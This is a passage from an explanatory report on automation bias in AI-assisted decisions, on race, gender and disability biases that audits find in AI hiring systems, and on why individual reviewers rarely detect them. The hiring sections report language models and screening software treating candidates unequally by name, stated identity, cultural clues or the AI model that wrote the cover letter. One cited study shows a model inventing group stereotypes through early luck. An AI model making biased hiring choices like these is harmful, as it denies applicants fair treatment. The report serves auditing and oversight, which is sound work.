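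Participants also rated their AI literacy higher after LLMimic, but the increase did not explain why they resisted persuasion. As with the French pupils, self-reported skills were a poor indicator of what the training had changed.

### What separates success from failure

Practice seems more promising than reading, but Puppart and Aru describe two earlier texts that worked. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text, about as long as the one the Estonian students read. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that an AI's performance drops on new kinds of data. With only 36 students, the Estonian trial is weak evidence against either result.

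Unlike a general call for scepticism, Chiang and Yin's warning describes where the AI is likely to fail. Someone who can recognise an unfamiliar kind of case can then reject more advice on those cases and keep accepting it on the rest. The reviewer in the previous section's worked example reached 84 right decisions out of 100 this way.

Just seeing an AI fail is less useful. In the Paderborn experiments, the simulated AI was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in three blocks of 24 images before returning to 90%. On average, participants would have seen about 29 wrong recommendations in those three blocks. Their trust fell and did not recover when the AI improved, but they used its later advice no better than its earlier advice.

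Peters and Scharlau had expected this experience to make people better at rejecting wrong advice. One reason it did not may be that participants could not reliably tell which recommendations had been wrong. The researchers describe giving feedback during practice with the shapes, but not once the AI's advice began. They also chose at random which recommendations would be wrong during the bad stretch, so participants could learn that the AI had got worse but not which kinds of image they should overrule it on.

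Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less, and they note that a bad first impression may also make people too reluctant to use it. They therefore kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their own experiments. A course that began with a series of spectacular mistakes could also make people too reluctant to use AI.

Feedback on every decision should help people learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, but the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux showed that it does not always do so. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it did not measure how much the feedback helped.

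Onboarding combines these ideas in a practice session with a particular AI system before people use it for real decisions. The session could include cases the system handles well and cases it handles poorly, and reveal the right answer after each decision. This requires cases with known answers, which a hospital can take from its past records much more easily than a personnel department can.

No experiment in this section compared the separate effects of practice, feedback and specific information about failures. The French workshop, for example, combined an explanation of how models work with discussion and practice, so any of these could have produced its effects. The pupils were also tested only two days after the workshop, so the study does not show whether they retained what they had learned for longer.

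### Support built into the interface

An employer could also change what people see when they make a decision. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of doing this in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

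One group of participants saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice. A second saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A third received guidance without the answer, so they had to work it out themselves. A fourth saw ordinary advice for comparison.

The changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including helpful advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the advice. Withholding the direct answer encouraged people to keep their own good answers, but they took much longer.

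Participants also tended to gain more confidence after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice. A reviewer who became more confident after a mistake would have little reason to recheck the decision.

Peters and Scharlau suggest that timing could matter, which may explain the apparent conflict between the disclaimer's partial success and the Paderborn result. They gave their instruction once, before the advice began, and cite a different experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced over-reliance. A permanent reminder does not depend on people remembering a course, although they may learn to ignore it.

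Richer explanations have not reliably improved judgement either. Across all displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants accepted about 72% of right advice and 61% of wrong advice. This gives a d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, of only about 0.3.

The form of an explanation may still matter. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI suggestions for decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning reduced under-reliance, but highlighting the relevant text had no measurable effect. Under-reliance could again have fallen because people became readier to accept any advice, so this result needs to be read alongside how they responded to wrong suggestions.

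A display that gave a trustworthy estimate of how likely the AI was to be right in each case could do more, because it would supply information that people lack. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a trial of this approach with 72 doctors who had already had AI training. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the display combines the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. If the colours were wrong on unusual cases, they would steer doctors towards mistakes where they most needed to think for themselves.

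Training and interface support also depend on each other. Training teaches doctors what to check when they see an amber signal, and the signal helps them decide which of the day's cases deserve the time.

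## Which biases current AI systems show in hiring

Recruiters learning to watch for biased recommendations need to know which biases to expect. Many newer AI hiring systems slightly favour women and Black candidates, mark down disabled candidates, or respond to details that few recruiters would think to check, such as which AI model wrote the cover letter. Some older systems favour White men, which is the bias most people would guess, because AI systems learn from what people have written and decided.

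### How a paired-resume audit works

Much of the evidence comes from paired-resume audits, in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for one feature, such as the name, and compare the outcomes. Economists first used the method on employers. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up resumes to employers in Boston and Chicago. Resumes with typically White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

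An audit of an AI system puts the system in the employer's place. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models this way:

1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies.
2. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of candidates, which made 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name.
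3. They gave the model one candidate at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They subtracted the percentage of Black-named candidates who got a "yes" from the percentage of White-named candidates who did.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs, and those pairs don't affect the difference in approval rates. In the other 1,396 pairs, it approved only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. The difference of 510 pairs means its approval rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named candidates. If names made no difference, the split would have been about even, and chance would almost never produce one this uneven.

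Because nothing else differs within a pair, the name must have caused the gap. However, names can also suggest social class, so the audit measures the effect of names, not strictly of race.

### The reversal of race and gender gaps

Earlier audits often found the bias most people would expect. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models significantly preferred White-associated profiles to Black-associated ones. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, the same type of text-matching model that supplied the moderate level of bias in the resume experiment.

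GPT-3.5-turbo fits this pattern, but it was the only pre-2024 model in the audit by Gao and colleagues. None of the 13 later models measurably favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more leaned the same way, but the evidence for them is weak after allowing for the number of models tested. The other four showed no measurable gap.

The researchers also compared men with women in 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, and the other two showed no gap. The table gives both results for some of the models, in percentage points.

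| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women (weak evidence) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names (weak evidence) | None detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

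Most of these gaps are small. If 1,000 White-named and 1,000 otherwise identical Black-named candidates applied, a gap of 1.04 percentage points would give the Black-named group about ten more interviews.

The evidence for a change over time is also limited, despite the number of models, because only one was released before 2024. Release date can't fully explain the differences either, since two models that Meta released within months of each other in 2024 had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may now be moving towards neutrality, but their evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's models. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.5-397B still favoured Black names by 1.04 points. The newest model in the audit dates from April 2026. Every model received only the company, job title, location and date of each advertisement, so results with full job descriptions could differ.

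### When the resume states race, gender and disability

Names are a poor way to test for bias against disabled people, since a name doesn't reveal a disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, instead gave each resume a short section stating the candidate's gender, race and whether they had a disability. They covered 177 occupations, accounting for nearly half of American employment, and had each of 29 models choose between two candidates 70,800 times. The candidates also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each characteristic affected the choices.

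Twenty of the 29 models had been trained to follow instructions, as commercial chatbots are. On average, these models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. On average, they also selected disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability, though some models favoured disabled candidates. All 20 favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates.

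These percentages describe small preferences. When a model chooses between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, "13% more often" means that it picks the woman about 53 times out of 100 and the man 47 times. A Black candidate would beat an identical White candidate about 52 times out of 100, and a disabled candidate would beat an identical non-disabled candidate about 48 times. By comparison, the "moderately" biased AI in the resume experiment favoured one group about 74% of the time for high-status jobs. Still, being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, and even a small preference affects many people when software screens millions of applications.

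The advantage for women grew with pay. It would be roughly 10% in occupations where pay was one standard deviation below average and roughly 15% where pay was one standard deviation above. This bias is stereotype-incongruent because it favours women most in well-paid jobs, which are stereotypically associated with men. The advantage for Black candidates also seemed to grow with pay, but the evidence was borderline (p = .051). The penalty for disabled candidates did not change with pay, but it was larger in occupations that employ more disabled people.

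Human employers have mostly shown different biases. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 169 field experiments in which Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women received 4% more. The comparison with AI is rough, because employers in those experiments could respond to as many applicants as they liked, whereas the models had to choose one of two. It also depends on which human study is used, since a large experiment with Fortune 500 companies found a gap of only about 9% between Black and White applicants. Even so, disabled applicants appear to face a smaller penalty from these models than from employers.

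### What post-training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. This second stage is called post-training or alignment. Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with versions that had not been post-trained. In these pairs, post-training raised the advantage for women from about 3% to 13%, the advantage for Black candidates from about 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from about 3% to 8%.

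The paper describes these changes as increases of 396%, 413% and 152%, but post-training made the models respond much more strongly to everything in the resume, not just identity. Before post-training, their choices barely depended on the candidates. Afterwards, the effects of gender and race were about five times as large, the effects of qualifications were 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, and the effect of disability was 2.5 times as large. So the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat relative to the effect of qualifications, while the disability penalty shrank relative to it. The disability penalty still grew in absolute terms, so a disabled candidate loses to an identical rival more often than before.

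Post-training also introduced a penalty for members of all three groups whose resumes listed no work experience, reducing their odds by 5% to 7% compared with similar candidates outside the group. For a woman applying for her first job, this would cancel about half of the usual advantage. This resembles what economists call statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about a person relies on beliefs about their group.

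To find out why disabled candidates fared worse, Wang and colleagues examined the training data for Olmo 3, the only models in their sample with fully public data. Of 110,295 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, 4.6% mentioned disability, while 5.8% mentioned gender and 5.1% mentioned race. Examples that argued for equal treatment were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. Post-training also shifted the models' internal processing less favourably for disability than for gender or race.

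That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model with more examples about disability. Their comparison of models before and after post-training is stronger evidence that post-training matters, though it can't show which part of post-training is responsible.

Post-training does not always shift bias in the same direction. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared language models with people on questions about whom they could imagine being close to. Answers often differed between models with and without post-training, but not in a consistent pattern across models.

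### Hiding the name

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 resumes converted to a standard Japanese format. Each model scored every resume from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names, and female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. The simplest remedy, telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, failed. It reduced the gap to 0.137, a change small enough to be due to chance. The preference for women varied little by type of job, though it was slightly stronger for secretaries than for doctors or finance managers.

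Removing the name eliminated almost all of the gap, which was inevitable because the male and female versions were otherwise identical. The result confirms that the models inferred gender from the name, but it doesn't show that hiding names would work on ordinary resumes, which contain other clues to gender. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the resumes after software replaced the names with a placeholder.

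Tan and colleagues tested how much those other clues reveal. They wrote 100 resumes without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version might mention Tamil and classical Indian dance, and another Mandarin and a robotics club. The job-related content stayed the same.

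The tested models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.91 out of 1. Human volunteers could also do so almost perfectly. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, could identify ethnicity from languages alone and inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies.

These details also affected which candidates the models favoured. In one test, 18 models compared each version with the same resume without the added details. On average, the most successful group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the least successful group's. Chinese men usually came first, Caucasian candidates also ranked high, and Indian and Malay candidates ranked lowest. Asking models to explain their reasoning before choosing did not reliably reduce the gap, which rose slightly on average, to 7.2 points.

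One objection is that a robotics club might be relevant to some jobs, and an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues respond that the groups ranked similarly across different types of occupation. In a smaller test where only the stated language differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models. This test weakens the objection about hobbies more than the one about Mandarin, since the models may have assumed that Mandarin was useful. The clues were also deliberately stereotypical, so the gaps may be smaller on real resumes.

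### A screening tool in real use

These experiments all used resumes that researchers had written or altered. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 4 million real applications from 3 million people. The employers all used screening software from one company, Pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The software, which is not a language model, has applicants play games meant to measure traits such as focus and willingness to take risks, then marks each person "recommend" or "do not recommend".

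The software's recommendations passed the four-fifths test, the US regulator's 80% rule of thumb, when all jobs were combined, but often failed it for individual jobs. About 26% of applications from Black candidates went to jobs where the software recommended Black candidates at less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The figure for Asian candidates was about 15%.

An overall average can hide gaps between groups when the gaps in different jobs offset each other. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the software recommends 60 of the White applicants and 30 of the Black applicants, and for the second it does the reverse. Both groups have an overall rate of 45%, although the recommendations for each job fail the test badly.

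When several employers use the same software, it can also reject the same applicant at each of them. Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that 4% of people who applied for ten positions got "do not recommend" for all ten, more than we would expect if employers had decided independently. The researchers estimate that equal selection rates would have produced 40,000 more recommendations for Asian and Black applicants.

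Unlike a paired-resume audit, this evidence covers real applicants, who differed in many ways besides race. The researchers don't know what caused the gaps.

### Why the audits disagree

The table compares the main results on race, ethnicity and gender.

| Source | System | Task | Clue to identity | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding models | Match resumes to jobs | Names | White candidates |
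| Gao and colleagues | 14 language models | Approve or reject one candidate | Names | White people and men in 2023; later, often Black people and women |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 instruction-trained models | Choose one of two candidates | Stated outright | Black people and women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five language models | Score one candidate | Japanese first names | Women |
| Tan and colleagues | 18 language models | Compare or score candidates | Languages, activities and hobbies | Chinese and Caucasian men |
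| Bommasani and colleagues | Game-based software | Recommend or reject | None given directly | Often White candidates |

The type of system probably explains part of the disagreement. Embedding models measure how similar two texts are and may lack the post-training that teaches chatbots to avoid prejudice. Game-based software doesn't read resumes.

The way a resume reveals identity may matter too. The word "Black" or "female" is an obvious cue for a model to apply what it learned about discrimination in post-training. A mention of Tamil might not be, even if the model could work out the candidate's ethnicity when asked. This would explain why minority candidates did well when Wang and colleagues stated race outright and badly in the Singapore experiment, though the two experiments also involved different ethnic groups and countries. But it can't be a complete explanation, because many of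 the models tested by Gao and colleagues favoured Black candidates from names alone.

The wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of racial bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them. Both effects appeared only when the resume stated the candidate's race.

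The task given to the model affects the size of the gap between groups more than its direction. A model with a slight bias may give two candidates the same answer when it approves or rejects them one at a time, but the bias will show when it can choose only one of them. It is therefore hard to compare a gap in percentage points from one audit with a finding of "13% more often" from another.

Some results still conflict. In *Open source AI hiring bots favor men*, an article for the technology news site The Register, Claburn (2025) describes research in which freely available models recommended men more often than women, particularly for well-paid jobs. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, also using several freely available models. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit to learn whether its own software favours men or women. It would need to test the software with its own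 job advertisements and the kind of resumes it receives.

### Applications written by AI

Some hiring biases are unrelated to race or gender. Many applicants now use AI to write their applications, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of model matters. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

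When the evaluators saw only the letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the candidate's resume, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Some evaluators also favoured their own letters. With the resume included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own.

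These differences are small compared with the average gap of 2.25 points between strong and moderate candidates, so they matter mainly in close cases. In the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model each candidate had used. Pagan and colleagues trace the preferences mostly to style, such as how readable a letter was and how closely it matched the advertisement.

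The two models that did worst were small ones that people can run for free on a laptop. Applicants who can't pay for a better model may therefore be at a disadvantage, even though the evaluator has no information about their income.

The bias may be larger when some applicants don't use AI. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues in which models preferred resumes they had written over human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

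### How a model can invent a bias

A model can also develop a bias that was not in its training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a game of filling jobs in an imaginary city. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose among four candidates, one from each of four made-up groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and was then told whether the person it chose had succeeded. Its goal was to make as many successful hires as possible. The model was not told that every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job.

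Suppose the first doctor a model hires from the Aima group fails by chance, and the first from the Tufa group succeeds. The Tufa now look like better doctors, so the model hires only them. Their success rate settles at around 90%, while the Aima record stays at no successes out of one. Five more Aima doctors would probably have brought that record to four or five successes out of six, but the model never hires them. Tech Brew describes a similar case in which a model stopped hiring a group as doctors after one failure and gave its members jobs as janitors.

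An early success can have the same effect, because there is little reason to try anyone else if the first Tufa doctor does well. This may be the more common cause, since 90% of first hires succeed. In either case, the Tufa doctors succeed as often as Aima doctors would have, so nothing in the model's results shows that its belief is false.

Psychologists call this a trade-off between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). People make the same mistake, and Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) had already studied how it can produce stereotypes in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. Wu and colleagues took their game from later work by Bai and colleagues with human players.

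Segregation was scored from 0 to 2 across four types of job, one of which required both warmth and competence. A group scores 0 if its members are spread evenly over the four types, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2 if they all do the same type. The score is 2 minus the entropy, in bits, of the group's distribution across the types. Random hiring would average 0.25 rather than 0, because 40 rounds are too few for a perfectly even spread.

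Human players averaged 0.84. The leading models in the study averaged 1.39, about 65% higher, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models generally segregated the groups more than older and smaller ones, even though they tend to do better on a standard test of social bias. That test consists of separate questions, so it can't detect a bias that develops over a series of decisions.

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the effect:

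- Having models reason step by step helped slightly, and making their answers more random mostly did not help.
- Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued fairness, helped in some cases.
- Adding diversity to the goal worked best. Almost all the models then segregated the groups less than random hiring would, although Gemini remained biased.
- Giving models relevant information about individuals also helped. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the segregation score by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape.

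Rewarding diversity could reduce the number of successful hires if groups really differ in, for example, education. But the models were also poor at finding real differences. In another version of the game, each group was best at one type of job. The two models tested identified the best group only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds did not help.

Bias forms more easily in the game than it would in most real hiring. Models learned the result of every hire immediately and, in the main version, knew nothing about candidates except their group. Software that assesses each resume separately, with no record of earlier hires, could not develop a bias this way. The risk is greater for AI agents that remember past decisions and learn how new employees performed.

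The favoured groups also changed from one game to the next, as they would if the biases came from early luck and not from training data. A recruiter working with such an agent could not know in advance which group to watch, and an audit before the agent started work would not find the bias.

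## Why reviewers fail to notice biased recommendations

A reviewer can miss an AI's bias because they don't know which pattern to look for, or because they see too few recommendations to tell a pattern from chance. Training can help with the first problem but not the second, because a bias that would be clear across a thousand recommendations may not be detectable in ten.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as a signal detection task in which people search for cues that a system is misbehaving. It says people may miss these cues because of poor interfaces, too little time, or gaps in attention, motivation or training. In hiring, however, a single recommendation may contain no cue.

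### How many people notice

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, measured how many people notice a biased hiring algorithm. They asked 260 German-speaking adults, mostly without experience in human resources, to try out an algorithm that the participants believed was real. For each of two jobs, participants saw eight male applicants with a photo, a name, a short work history and a score from 0 to 100. They could change the scores, then saw two finalists and said whether they were satisfied with them.

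Two of the eight applicants for each job had Turkish names, and each was paired with an equally qualified German applicant. Half the participants saw nearly identical scores within each pair. For the other half, the algorithm scored each Turkish applicant about 10 points lower than his German counterpart and never chose a Turkish finalist.

At the end, the researchers asked whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 people who had seen the biased version, 54 (42%) said yes, so nearly 60% missed the bias. But 15 of the 130 people who had seen the unbiased version (12%) also said yes. If 12% of those who didn't notice the bias said yes anyway, only about 34% of the people who saw the biased version had noticed it.

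The question may also have helped people, because it named the bias they were meant to notice. Recruiters rarely get such a prompt. But experienced recruiters might be more alert than these participants, and the study did not test them.

### Whether noticing bias reduces reliance

According to the paper's abstract, relying less on the algorithm led people to notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite the study for the reverse claim, repeated earlier, that people who notice bias rely less on the AI. The experiment doesn't establish either claim.

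Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach randomly assigned people to the biased or unbiased version, so they can show that bias reduced reliance. Participants with the biased version made score corrections about 25% larger on average and were dissatisfied with 60% of the final selections, compared with 50% in the other group. But the researchers did not control who noticed the bias. They asked about it only once, after both jobs, so they acknowledge that they can't tell when people noticed.

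Among people with the biased version, those who changed the scores more were no more likely to report bias, but those who disliked the finalists were more likely to. For the manager's job, 52% of dissatisfied participants reported bias, compared with 23% of satisfied ones, and the figures for the software job were similar. Some people may have disliked the selection because they saw that it excluded Turkish applicants. Others may have disliked it for another reason, looked harder and then spotted the bias. Careful people might also be more likely both to dislike the selection and to notice the bias, without either causing the other.

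An experiment could separate these explanations by telling a random half of participants about the bias. Gaudeul and colleagues warned some professionals about a discriminatory AI, and they relied on it no less than others relied on a fair one. This result is a reason to doubt that awareness alone reduces reliance, although being told about a bias may affect people less than discovering it.

People can also correct a bias without identifying it. In the German experiment, participants raised one Turkish applicant's score for the manager's job by 4.7 points with the biased version and by 0.8 with the unbiased one. They may have thought his score was too low for his work history. The recruiters at Jobindex also reduced a gender imbalance they could hardly have seen. Checking each person's qualifications therefore has some value even if the reviewer never sees the overall pattern.

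### A stereotype as a template for suspicion

People may notice bias more easily when it matches a familiar stereotype, because they already know which groups to compare, for which jobs, and in which direction to expect a difference. When the bias is the reverse of the stereotype, they expect a difference in the wrong direction. When no stereotype matches the bias, as when hiring software favours cover letters written by a particular AI model, reviewers may never think to compare letters by model.

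Wilson and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the resume experiment, but it remains a hypothesis. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested only bias against Turkish applicants, without a comparison version in which the bias was reversed.

A template would work much like a higher starting estimate of the chance of bias. Suppose an AI recommends two of four equally qualified candidates, two White and two Black. An AI that ignored race would recommend both White candidates one time in six, while an AI that always favoured White candidates would do so every time. That recommendation therefore multiplies the odds of that bias by six. A reviewer who started 30% sure that the AI favoured White candidates should now be about 72% sure.

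If the AI recommends both Black candidates, the evidence for the opposite bias is just as strong. But a reviewer who initially gave that bias a 2% chance should now give it only 11%, and would have to see the same result three times to pass 80%. The starting figures are invented, but they show how a sensible person could miss a reversed bias. The mistake would be the starting estimate, which is out of date now that several newer models slightly favour Black candidates.

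Research on how people judge human decisions gives the hypothesis some indirect support. In *How status and stereotypes impact attributions to discrimination*, O'Brien, Kinias and Major (2008) describe earlier findings that people are more likely to blame discrimination when the victim belongs to a lower-status group than the person who rejected them, and propose that stereotypes about the setting also matter. Experiments on race have only partly supported the proposal, since the setting affected how people explained the rejection of Black victims but not of White ones. These studies asked people to interpret a rejection, not to spot a pattern across many recommendations.

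### When a familiar pattern goes unnoticed

People can miss bias even when it follows a familiar stereotype. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar, reports three experiments with 769 people and a prototype AI that identified emotions from faces. Some participants saw training images in which all the happy faces were White and all the unhappy faces were Black. Others saw images of only one race. The researchers then asked participants whether the AI treated all racial groups equally.

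Most participants reported no bias. They began to see it when the AI made biased mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading White people's correctly. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and White participants, Black participants were more likely to see bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. This fits the idea that people recognise bias by comparing it with what they have experienced, but they may also be more alert to unfair treatment of their own group. In Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, Sundar says people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't".

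The cue that worked in these experiments, a visible error, is mostly missing from hiring. Anyone can see that an AI is wrong when it calls a smiling face sad. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been.

A familiar stereotype can even make bias seem acceptable. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. They collected 506 situations in which the model's choices differed between groups, then had 500 Americans compare 306 of them in pairs and say which of each pair more urgently needed a bias review.

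Participants often considered whether the AI's behaviour seemed realistic. In one case, the AI was more likely to set off an outdoor siren when it met a stranger if it was playing a woman. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another found it realistic. The researchers had told everyone that a difference existed, so the study measured which differences people object to rather than which ones they notice. A stereotype may help a reviewer notice a pattern but also make that pattern seem acceptable.

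The size of the difference influenced participants less than whether everyone in a group had made the same choice. A reviewer who judges the same way might react to an AI that rejects every woman but overlook one that rejects 70% of women and 50% of equally qualified men.

Whether reviewers notice bias also depends on what they see on screen. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they see who was accepted or who was rejected. People expect the groups on the list they see to be equal in size, and they overlook what they could work out about the people not listed.

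For example, suppose 40 men and 20 women apply, all equally qualified, and an AI recommends ten of each. The shortlist looks balanced, but the AI has recommended 25% of the men and 50% of the women. A reviewer who saw the 30 men and 10 women it rejected might suspect a problem that isn't visible in the shortlist.

### How many recommendations it takes

Suppose a reviewer knows which two groups to compare and counts without error. By convention, researchers take a pattern seriously if chance alone would produce one at least as uneven no more than 5% of the time. They also usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a bias that exists.

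An AI that always favours the same group would meet the 5% standard for statistical significance after six choices between equally qualified candidates, because an unbiased AI would favour one group six times in a row only about 3% of the time. Participants in the German experiment saw only four Turkish applicants, each with a lower score than his German counterpart. All four differences would point the same way by chance one time in eight, although the size of the gaps gave attentive participants further evidence of bias.

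A weaker bias takes more recommendations to detect. In the resume experiment, the moderately biased AI favoured White candidates over Black ones for high-status jobs 83.5% of the time. Suppose a reviewer sees 15 such recommendations and suspects bias if at least 12 favour the same group. The reviewer would wrongly suspect an unbiased AI 3.5% of the time and correctly suspect the biased one 77% of the time. So about 15 recommendations nearly meet the 80% target, but each participant saw only one scenario at this level of bias.

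The calculation assumes that the recommendations are independent, but 15 recommendations for the same vacancy may all reflect one quirk, such as a preference for a certain qualification. They would then provide less evidence than 15 recommendations for different jobs.

Reviewers who don't know what to look for need more recommendations to check, because testing many features produces false alarms. A reviewer who tests 20 unrelated features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent bias in a fair system. Dividing the 5% among the 20 features solves this problem but raises the number of recommendations needed from about 15 to about 30. A reviewer with a template avoids this extra work by knowing which feature to test.

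### Why small gaps are invisible to one person

The biases researchers have found in language models are often much smaller. In the paired-resume audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in only 5.8% of pairs and favoured the White-named candidate in 68% of those.

If p is the share of these differing pairs that favour one group, the number needed is approximately:

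n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The 0.98 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% target. With p at 0.683, n is about 57. Only 5.8% of pairs differ, so a reviewer would have to see nearly 1,000 matched pairs to find 57 that differ.

Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so a reviewer can only compare the approval rates of two groups, and ordinary variation between people hides a small gap. The table shows roughly how many cases each method needs to detect four of the gaps in the audit, assuming the two groups are equal in size and equally qualified on average.

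| Model and comparison | Gap in approval rate | Matched pairs needed | Unmatched applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 5.80 points for women | 220 | 870 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 2.12 points for White names | 980 | 2,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, race | 1.04 points for Black names | 6,700 | 36,000 |
| Gemma-4-31B, race | 0.67 points for Black names | 3,900 | 87,000 |

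Gemma's bias takes fewer matched pairs to detect than DeepSeek's, even though Gemma's gap is smaller, because Gemma rarely gave the two candidates different answers and favoured Black names more consistently when it did.

A reviewer would need to see about 5,700 applicants to notice racial bias in GPT-3.5-turbo's recommendations. Recruiters at Jobindex looked at about 106 candidates for a typical job, so one of them would need to fill about 54 jobs, remember every recommendation, and know each applicant's race. If only 10% of applicants were Black, the number needed would rise to about 17,000. The software might well have changed before anyone had seen that many.

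A larger sample also can't correct for differences between the groups. If the men who apply for a job have more experience on average than the women, even a fair system may approve more men. Someone has to account for experience and other relevant qualifications before treating the gap as evidence of bias.

### What individuals and audits can each do

An attentive reviewer could plausibly notice that an AI rejects nearly everyone from one group, but no reviewer, however well trained, can reliably detect a gap of one or two percentage points from their own work. An employer can detect such a gap by pooling the records of all its reviewers or by submitting matched resumes to the software. Matched resumes are usually more efficient, because an auditor can create thousands of pairs that would never occur among real applicants. The employer still needs pooled records to see what happens to real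 applicants, and it needs to examine those records job by job so that opposite gaps don't cancel out.

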